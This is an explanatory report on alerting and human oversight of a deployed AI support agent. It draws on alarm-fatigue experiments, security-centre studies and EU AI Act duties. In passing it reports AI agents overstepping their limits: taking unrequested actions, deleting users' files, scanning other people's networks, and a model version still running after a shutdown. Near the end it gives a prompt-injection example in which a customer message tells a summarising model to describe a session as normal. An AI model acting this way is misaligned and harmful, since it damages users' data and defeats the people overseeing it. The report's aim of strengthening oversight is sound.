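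Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the eventual discovery of the intrusion to a system in which a language model sorts security signals and looks for connections between them. Several monitoring tools had already produced signals while the attack was under way, but noze reports that nobody raised the signals' alert level as they should have. People therefore didn't see the separate signals as one serious incident.

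The monitoring had recorded evidence that deserved a faster response, so the failure was in how the alerts were graded. One possible fix is to raise related warnings to critical when different tools flag the same machine within a short time. However, a routine software release could also set off several tools at once, and this incident doesn't show how many false alarms the rule would cause. The operator would have to test it on past records.

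The alert on 19 July didn't end the incident immediately either. OpenAI stopped the active hacking evaluations soon after it began investigating. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main family of models. On 29 July, they found another version from that family still running and shut it down.

Finding every running copy took ten days from the first alert. An operator who measures response time only until someone opens an alert would miss most of that delay. The company running the support agent could keep a current list of its agents, the accounts they use and how to stop each one, then practise stopping them all and record how long it takes.

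## Experiments on how people respond to graded alarms

Sorting alerts into critical, warning and informational helps only if people respond better to these levels than to a single type of alarm. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s, mostly in simulated control rooms and cockpits. The levels in their experiments usually show how likely an alarm is to be true, while an operator's levels show how soon someone must act. If the operator keeps doubtful alerts out of the critical level, that level also indicates that an alert is likely to be true.

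Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed these "likelihood alarm displays" in 1988 and tested a four-level version on people who were also doing a tracking task, such as keeping a cursor on a target. Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007) that the graded display improved responses to alarms when the tracking was hard but had no effect on the tracking itself. Wiczorek and Manzey point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014) that the experiment had only four participants.

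### A simulated chemical plant

Wiczorek and Manzey had 60 people calculate and order chemicals while also deciding whether to repair containers of the finished product. An automatic system checked a new container every eight seconds and raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, of which 43% were true. Some participants saw a red alarm for every alert. Others saw a red alarm for 16 of the 68 alerts, of which 88% were true, and an amber warning for the other 52, of which 29% were true.

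Participants who couldn't verify the alerts responded to about 70% of them when there was only one kind of alarm. When the alerts came in two colours, they responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. They also completed more orders, probably because they spent less time on doubtful alerts.

In another version, participants could click to check whether a container was faulty. Both alarm systems then led to equally few wrong decisions, but people with a single alarm checked 92% of alarms, while people with two colours checked 92% of the warnings and only 37% of the red alarms. The two-colour group still completed more orders. Someone on call for an agent can usually open a session to check it, so the main benefit of alarm levels for them may be saving time.

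Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), repeated the no-checking version of the experiment with 44 students and added a system with three alert colours. The three systems had two, three and four levels, including the green light for a normal container.

| System | Alert | Share that were true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---:|---:|
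| Two levels | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with four alarm levels and the most with two. They improved because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed didn't differ significantly, and neither did their work on the orders.

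The response rates explain most of this. If students couldn't tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, they would make about 35 wrong decisions with two levels, 22 with three and 18 with four. Ignoring all 68 red alarms in the two-level system would have produced only 29. With three levels, the best strategy is to answer the red alarms and ignore the yellow warnings, which gives 17 wrong decisions. The best possible result with four levels is also 17. The fourth level therefore didn't improve the best possible result, but students came closer to the best strategy when they had it.

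Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that students had simplified the four levels to two by ignoring yellow and treating amber much like red. They later tested a single alarm that went off only for what had been amber and red alerts, so 69% of its alarms were true. Students answered nearly all of them and missed fewer faulty containers than with any other system, even though the alarm itself missed more faults. The settings and group sizes suggest that the comparison groups were largely the original 44 students, so this isn't an independent confirmation.

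In these experiments, the middle level changed behaviour mostly by giving people alerts they could ignore. An operator might get much of the same benefit by raising the threshold for critical alerts and putting the rest on a list for later. This would be less risky than in the chemical plant, where a warning expired within seconds, because a warning about the support agent's browser tools is still useful the next morning.

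### Cockpit experiments that found no benefit

Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while a small display showed nearby aircraft, with a new one appearing every ten seconds. An imperfect alert warned of aircraft that would come within three miles. In some sessions the alert had one level, "conflict", and in others it also had a middle level, "traffic", for aircraft that would pass at almost exactly three miles.

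Overall, the extra level didn't make pilots respond faster in either experiment. In the first, it made their tracking about 7% worse. It sped up responses when tracking was easy and slowed them when tracking was hard. In the second, it made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when tracking was hard. Colcombe's dissertation describes four experiments, probably including some of the same ones, and reports that the extra level didn't make false alarms less harmful.

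A likely reason for the disagreement with the chemical-plant results is how much the levels improved the top alert. The cockpit percentages below come from the numbers of alerts that Wickens and Colcombe report:

| Experiment | Single alert true | Top level true | Middle level true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemical plant, three levels | 43% | 88% | 29% |
| First cockpit experiment | 78% | 81% | 48% |
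| Second cockpit experiment | 72% | 71% | 50% |

In the chemical plant, adding a warning level doubled the share of red alarms that were true. In the cockpit, the top alert was about as reliable as before, and the pilots had another signal to interpret while their hands and eyes were busy. This explanation is an inference, since the experiments also differed in task and participants. Operators can still check whether critical alerts become clearly more reliable after they add a warning level. If not, the new level probably just adds work.

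### When most alarms are false

People who have heard many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested this effect on 138 undergraduates doing a demanding coordination task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and had three levels of urgency, shown in green, yellow and red. Probability matching means responding to roughly the same share of alarms as one expects to be true.

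Probability matching can cause staff to miss most faults even when the detector catches nearly all of them. The hourly alert considered earlier catches 99% of the support agent's faults, but only about 29% of its alerts are real. If staff answered 29% of the alerts without being able to tell which were real, they would respond to only about 29% of the faults. Labelling the alert critical wouldn't make it more likely to be real, and staff would learn that from experience.

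Reviewing earlier work, Wiczorek and colleagues associate slow or missing responses with alarms that are true less than half the time. In the chemical-plant experiments, students answered nearly all the alarms when 69% or more were true. An operator could therefore start by aiming for at least two thirds of critical alerts to be true. This is only a rough target, because it is based on groups of about 15 students doing one task.

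Wickens and Colcombe, citing a review by Wickens and Dixon, say an alert must be at least about 75% accurate for people to do better with it than without it. Below that, people may keep depending on an alert they would do better to ignore.

That figure counts the times an alarm correctly stays silent as well as the times it correctly sounds, so it is of little use for judging alerts for rare faults. The support agent's hourly alert is well above the limit, even though most of the alerts it sends are false.

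### Trusting silence too much

Wickens and Colcombe use "compliance" for acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for assuming all is well when none does. False alarms reduce compliance, so people ignore real alarms, while missed faults reduce reliance, so people spend more time watching the raw data themselves.

Relying on an alert is useful as long as it catches nearly everything. For the second cockpit experiment, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold of the single-level alert, which raised false alarms from 10 to 16 and cut missed conflicts from 10 to 4. Across both kinds of alert, tracking error was about 11% lower than in the first experiment, which fits the idea that pilots in the second spent less time watching the traffic display. These pilots also distinguished conflicts from harmless aircraft much more accurately, an improvement that Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain.

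This result favours a low threshold, while the chemical-plant experiments favour a high one. The difference may again come from the share of alerts that are real. Even with the lower threshold, about 70% of the cockpit alerts were real, and Wickens and Colcombe caution against assuming the same benefit where most alerts are false. Colcombe's dissertation also reports the opposite effect, that more false alarms made tracking worse.

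When people rely on alerts, a fault that triggers none can continue for as long as they assume that no alert means no problem. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish this complacency, in which people fail to notice that advice is missing, from following advice that is wrong. An operator who mistakenly believed that AWS's anomaly detector covered Claude on Bedrock could have gone months without noticing that alerts were missing. More reliable alerts would make this mistake more likely, because people would have less reason to check the spending themselves. Comparing total spending with the budget once a week, whether or not there has been an alert, would limit how long such a fault lasts.

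### How closely the laboratory resembles on-call work

The laboratory tasks share one important feature with on-call work, which is that people have something else to do when the alarm sounds. Most other features are different:

| | Laboratory tasks | On-call work for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| How common faults are | 30% of containers, over half of aircraft | About three faulty hours in a 720-hour month |
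| Time between items to judge | 6 to 10 seconds | Hours or days between alerts |
| Time to respond | Seconds | Minutes for critical alerts, hours for warnings |
| Experience with the alarm | A few hours at most | Months |
| Feedback | Immediate during practice in the chemical plant | Often late, or none if nobody investigates |

The penalties also differ, so a response rate that was sensible in the chemical plant experiment could be a costly mistake on call. Students lost two points for an unnecessary repair and two for a missed fault, so they were right to ignore any alert with less than a 50% chance of being true. For an agent, checking an alert costs much less than missing a fault. If a check takes $20 of an engineer's time and 29% of alerts are real, checking is worthwhile as long as catching a real fault saves more than $69. The retry loop spends that much in 23 minutes.

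Unlike the participants in these experiments, someone on call may be asleep or may have gone weeks without seeing a real fault. The finding most likely to apply to on-call staff is that people adjust their responses to how often each kind of alert has been true. The exact response rates probably don't transfer, so an operator should record how often its own staff investigate alerts at each level and how often they find a fault.

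### People who supervise AI agents

Experiments on agent supervision mostly involve permission requests, where the agent waits for an answer before it acts. These requests are easier to respond to than usage alerts in one respect, because no money is lost while the person decides.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond them. One group had to approve or refuse every action. For another group, a language model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the remaining ten actions to the person. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading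 private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Person decides everything | Model filters first | Person sets rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Removing routine prompts saved time but didn't make people more careful with the rest. With the filter, 70% of prompts were for unrequested actions, up from 39%, yet people approved slightly more of them. This doesn't fit probability matching, perhaps because participants had no practice or feedback to teach them how often the assistant overstepped. Staff who get fewer, better alerts because of a filter may likewise need to know how reliable those alerts have been.

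Some approvals weren't really mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that many people would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, which are still high for actions that include permanently deleting a file and posting publicly that the user is away.

People who set their own rules blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than people who decided everything, by about 20 percentage points. That difference was statistically significant, but their difference from the filtered group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some extra participants for the rules group alone, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The 67% approval rate partly reflects who saw the prompts, since people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts for it.

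The experiment can't show what happens after months of routine prompts, because each person saw at most 18 in a session of about 11 minutes. User reports give some idea. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. These reports cover only cases that ended in damage, so they don't show how often people approve without looking.

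*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners varied their oversight with the risk and importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. It also cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. An operator therefore shouldn't treat a long run of dismissed warnings as proof that the threshold is too low. To check, someone could reopen a random sample of the warnings and count how many were real.

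The "ask" rule in Yan's experiment also works as a middle level. Participants chose it for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Operators could respond the same way to a usage warning that only prompts them to judge whether the spending looks acceptable. For the support agent, the company could decide beforehand that if nobody explains a warning within four hours, the agent slows down until someone does.

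## Who should be notified and what the alert should say

Hospital staff and security teams receive far more alarms than participants in laboratory experiments did, and a smaller share of their alarms are real. Field studies of these groups suggest ways to reduce the number of usage alerts but offer less evidence on who should receive an alert and what it should say, so much of the advice on those points is based on judgement.

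### How many alerts staff receive

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from bedside monitors in five intensive-care units for 31 days. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed four years of alerts from a security operations centre, where a team watches a US supercomputing centre's computers for attacks. Teuwen and Zambon (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied a commercial security centre that monitors other organisations' networks. In cloud operations, *AlertGuardian* (2026) and *Bian Que* (2026) each present software that filters alerts for engineers and report results from a company that uses it.

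| Study | Alerts a day | How many mattered |
|---|---:|---|
| Drew and colleagues | About 82,500 | 88.8% of the 12,671 alarms checked were false |
| Yang and colleagues | 24,000–134,000 | 0.01% were linked to a successful attack |
| Teuwen and Zambon | About 77,000 | 42 incidents in 390 days |
| *AlertGuardian* | 300,000 | The software filtered out 95% |
| *Bian Que* | – | 80% needed no action before the software was in use |

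These figures aren't directly comparable. The hospital count includes silent text messages, and audible alarms alone came to 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes. Teuwen and Zambon counted alerts from some rules that the security centre had already switched off, so its analysts saw fewer. Even 24,000 alerts a day is about 2,700 for each of the nine people on the supercomputing centre's security team, although software handled some of them automatically from 2020.

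Drew and colleagues describe a death reported in the news in 2010, in which a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing the alarms, and US health officials concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Responding to alarms also takes up 35% of intensive-care nurses' working time, according to an estimate cited in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review of earlier research.

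### Accurate alerts that need no action

In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), one security analyst estimated that 99% of the alarms at his centre were false. The researchers interviewed 21 people at seven centres and found that most of these false alarms were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matches legitimate activity. One company sold a drop-leaf table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

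Yang and colleagues classified 49% of their alerts as benign triggers and at least another 27% as failed attacks. Usage alerts can also be accurate but require no action, such as when the support agent's spending passes its limit because more customers wrote in. More precise token counts wouldn't prevent this alert, so the operator has to change the limit or lower the alert's level.

Alert levels don't help if the top level is also full of false alarms. The hospital's monitors had four levels, from a silent message to a continuous "crisis" sound. About 82% of the crisis alarms that Drew and colleagues checked were false, compared with 93% of the warnings (calculated from their counts for each type of alarm). One patient caused 45% of all the alarms they checked, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

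Some of the hospital's alarms were also set at the wrong level. The manufacturer had chosen a silent message for one type of irregular heartbeat, but the hospital raised it to an audible warning, which sounded 4,361 times in the month. About 95% of those alarms were false, and treatment guidelines called for no action even when they were true. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022), a study of Huawei Cloud, also found misleading severity levels, unclear alert names and outdated rules.

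### What reduced the load

A small number of sources often cause most of the alerts, so the operator should look at those first. Another of the hospital's patients set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135, and the alarm limit was 130. A nurse could have raised that patient's limit to 150. At the commercial security centre, a minority of rules produced most of the alerts, and the vast majority never fired. An operator can find these sources by sorting last month's usage alerts by agent and rule.

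A short delay before an alarm sounds can also prevent many alarms. One heart unit had 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart's electrical signal that matters only if it lasts at least a minute. Only 9% lasted that long, so a one-minute delay would have prevented about nine in ten. A rolling total can similarly filter out brief peaks in spending.

Operators can also group repeated alerts. Yang and colleagues traced one attack on a database server that produced 1,101 alerts, 1,069 of them the same type. Teuwen and Zambon found that rules with no limit on repeats caused significantly more work for analysts, but they measured work by counting alerts, so a limit on repeats would reduce it almost by definition.

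*AlertGuardian* reduced 300,000 alerts a day to about 15,000, or about ten a minute. A language model then reads each minute's remaining alerts and decides whether an engineer needs to act. The paper reports 98% accuracy for this decision, which means about 29 mistakes a day. If engineers were needed in only 1% of minutes, software that never called them would be 99% accurate, so the number of real faults the model failed to report would be a more useful figure.

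*Bian Que* reports that the number of alerts fell by 75% in the six months after the company introduced the software, and the share needing no action fell from 80% to 15%. For every 100 alerts before the change, about 20 were useful and 80 were useless. Afterwards, there were about 21 useful alerts and 4 useless ones. This is a good result because the number of useful alerts hardly changed, but a before-and-after comparison at one company can't show whether the software hid any real faults. *Bian Que* attributes most of the drop to catching bad software releases and slow declines before they triggered alerts.

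Reducing noise doesn't help operators find faults that the monitoring can't detect. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues studied.

### Who should receive each alert

AWS recommends sending problems caused by an agent to the team that develops it and infrastructure problems to the operations team. To tell them apart, it suggests checking whether the extra cost or activity comes from a particular agent. The developers should also learn which behaviour caused the rise, because extra reasoning, extra tool calls and growing memory need different fixes.

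This rule works well for deciding who investigates, but less well for deciding who should stop the spending. The support agent's retry loop would appear under the agent's name, but the cause might be a broken order database that the operations team runs. The developers may also be asleep. Whoever is on call should therefore have permission to stop any agent, and the right team can look for the cause afterwards.

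AWS guidance recommends automated investigation for performance problems, human review for unusual behaviour and immediate escalation for security problems. A rise in spending could belong to any of these groups. To help identify the cause, the operator can compare the calls its own program counted with the calls the provider billed. If the program counted 10,000 and the provider billed 13,600, someone else may be using the operator's keys, and the alert should go to security. In a retry loop, both counts would rise together.

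Finance and security teams may each miss a problem that the other could recognise. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* quotes a researcher at the security company Forcepoint as saying that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work. Forcepoint has a commercial interest in this claim, but the small agency whose stolen keys cost it $14,000 did learn of the attack from its bill.

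For the support agent, the company could divide the work like this:

| Recipient | When to notify them | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Critical alert, at any hour | Stop the session or the agent |
| Team that owns the agent | Warning, in working hours, and a report after any critical alert | Find the cause and fix it |
| Finance | The forecast exceeds the budget | Approve the cost or ask for a cut |
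| Security | Calls from an unknown source, or an action the agent should never take | Revoke keys and save the records |
| Affected customer | The company stops or delays their session | Continue with a member of staff |
| Outside organisation | A fault reaches its systems, or it can help stop the fault | Protect its systems or block access |

The team that owns the agent can read the informational entries at a weekly review.

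The message to the customer only needs to explain that the agent can't finish the request and that a person will reply within a stated time. It doesn't need to mention tokens or budgets. If the agent may already have issued a refund or changed an account, the message should include that too.

Companies that monitor other organisations' systems can also report too much. Some analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed doubtful alarms to customers because they feared fines or looking incompetent. An operator with outside clients should agree with each client in advance which events to report, then check occasionally whether the messages were useful.

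Outsiders also need a way to reach the operator. Members of the DN42 network suspected trouble with the scanning agent on the first day, before the operator saw the $6,531 bill. An agent that contacts other people's systems should give the owners a contact address that someone monitors and a phone number for urgent problems.

### When nobody responds

In 2013, attackers broke into the US retailer Target. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's new security software detected the attackers' malicious program, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis. The Minneapolis team took no action. The software could have deleted the program automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off.

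The operator should choose one named person to receive a critical alert first, because if it goes to a whole group, each member can assume that someone else is handling it. If that person doesn't acknowledge the alert within five minutes, software can notify a backup, and after another five minutes, a manager. If nobody has answered after 15 minutes, the software can stop the session. At $3 a minute, the retry loop would cost $45 over that time.

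If each of the three people notified misses one alert in five, about one alert in 125 will be missed by all three. This assumes they miss alerts independently, which isn't true if the phone service fails or they are all on the same flight. The automatic stop covers those cases.

Acknowledging an alert only shows that someone has seen it, so the software should notify the backup again if spending is still above the limit 15 minutes later. An unanswered warning also needs a deadline, but the deadline can fall within working hours.

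### What the message should contain

Security analysts complained to Alahmadi and colleagues about alarms with one-sentence descriptions that didn't explain what had triggered them. The analysts had to look up the rule and search the raw data before they could decide whether anything was wrong. A usage alert that says only "budget threshold exceeded" would create the same work.

Analysts also lost time when they didn't know about recent changes. One analyst's team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic and eventually learned that somebody had installed a new security tool. The networking staff, who sat next to them, hadn't known about it either. An alert about an agent could list every release, price change and new tool from the past few days.

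A recipient needs these details:

| Detail | What it helps the recipient decide |
|---|---|
| Agent and session | What to stop |
| Measure, limit and usual value | How unusual the reading is |
| Start time | Which changes or events to check |
| Cost so far and forecast | How quickly to act |
| Action the agent is repeating | Whether it is stuck or making progress |
| Recent changes | What to undo first |
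| Anything already stopped | Whether customers are affected |
| Runbook | What to do next |

An alert should show the usual value as prominently as the alert level. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 58% of security staff said they judged alerts by what they knew of normal activity, compared with 47% who used the severity rating. Only 20 people took part, so the gap means little, but the survey suggests that many people want to compare alerts with normal activity themselves.

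AWS recommends a runbook for each type of anomaly, with searches to run, likely causes and immediate ways to limit the damage. The alert should link to the runbook for that anomaly so that someone woken by the alert doesn't have to search for it. It should also link to the session record instead of including the conversation, because many people may read the alert and a customer's messages can contain private information.

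### Whether added context speeds up diagnosis

Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, tested giving analysts added context at a working security centre. They first watched five junior analysts carry out 400 investigations. The analysts often skipped useful information, and they searched only once for how often the same alert had fired before.

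The researchers then added a panel to the analysts' screen that filled in some facts automatically, offered ready-made searches for related alerts and reminded analysts what to check. About a year after the first study, four other junior analysts used the panel in 36 investigations of alerts from the original set.

With the panel, the median number of actions fell from 8 to 5.5 for alerts caused by simulated attacks. Analysts also looked for related alerts in all of these investigations, up from half without the panel. For harmless alerts, the median stayed at about 4. The test was small, compared different groups of people, and measured actions instead of minutes, but it is the most direct evidence here that context helps.

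The panel would help an operator with many false alarms much less. About 29% of the alerts from the support agent's hourly rule are real. If the medians from this test are treated as averages, the panel would cut the work per alert by 14% at that rate, and by less than 1% if only 1% of alerts were real. Removing false alarms should therefore come before writing better messages.

The order of the details may matter too. Kersten and colleagues had previously taught junior analysts to check whether an alert was relevant, then look for related alerts, learn about the affected computer, and finally look for evidence of an attack. This raised the odds of a correct decision by 167%, which would take someone from being right half the time to being right about 73% of the time.

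A language model can write the summary for a complicated alert. *AlertGuardian* does this by grouping the important alerts, identifying a likely cause and suggesting a fix. Its 98% accuracy figure covers only the decision about whether engineers need to act, so it doesn't show that the summaries are correct or that they save time.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on language models that help run networks and computer services. It reports fairly strong evidence for using models to read data and diagnose problems, but much less for using them to change settings. This supports using a model to draft an alert, but not yet letting it raise a spending cap.

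Bilal and colleagues also warn that attackers can plant misleading text in the records a model reads. For instance, a customer could write a message telling the model to describe the session as normal. The monitoring software should therefore fill in the costs, times and limits directly, and the model should write only the description of what the agent was doing. If the model fails or is slow, the alert should go out without the description.

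### Sample messages

The three messages below are for the support agent and describe unrelated days. The critical one reports the retry loop, whose spending has passed the limit of $150 in an hour.

> **CRITICAL: The support agent is spending an extra $3 a minute.** Stop session 4821, check that spending falls, then open the retry-loop runbook. The agent spent $152 in the past hour, compared with its usual $8 and its limit of $150. The problem started on 11 June at 02:10 UTC, 48 minutes ago, and has added $144 so far. The order search fails and the program resends the same request every second. It has sent 2,880 requests. Release 42 turned off the $1 session cap yesterday at 17:30. If the session keeps running, it will spend another $180 an hour and reach the $600 daily cap at about 05:15, which will stop the agent for all customers. Nothing has been stopped yet. If nobody acknowledges this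 alert, software will stop the session at 03:13.

The first line contains the action because that may be all the engineer can see on a locked phone. The warning about the browser tools can start with the budget, since the recipient has several hours to respond.

> **WARNING: The support agent is on course to exceed September's budget. Review is due by 13:00 today.** The agent spent $332 yesterday, 1 September, compared with a daily limit of $300 and a usual $200. At that rate it will spend $9,960 this month, and the $7,500 budget will run out on 23 September. Release 57 added browser tools on the evening of 31 August, and each request now has about 6,600 more input tokens. The agent is not repeating actions. The number of calls is normal, and no session has used the new tools. Nothing has been stopped, and customers are not affected. The next step is to remove the tools or ask finance to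 approve the extra cost. The runbook for new tools explains both.

The informational entry goes into the record for the weekly review. It includes the cost per session so the reader can see that the rise came from extra customers.

> **INFORMATIONAL: The support agent had 18% more sessions than usual. No action is needed.** On 12 August, it had 1,180 sessions, made 11,800 calls and cost $236, compared with the usual 1,000 sessions, 10,000 calls and $200. This alert was recorded because the cost passed $220. The cost per session was unchanged at $0.20, and there were no releases in the past week. If every day of a 30-day month cost this much, the total would be $7,080, against a budget of $7,500.

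An operator can test a draft alert by showing it to someone who doesn't work on the agent and asking what they would do. If they need to open another page to answer, the alert should include the detail they had to look up.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to monitor each system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think using a system as instructed could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

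After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. The article sets no spending limits or alert levels, and an unexpectedly large bill would not normally count as a serious incident.

The 2026 amendment postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

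An agent that answers questions about deliveries would probably not be high-risk, but it probably would be if the company later used it to decide which customers could buy on credit. The operator would then need to add the provider and the authorities to its contact list, and name someone to decide when to report an incident to them.
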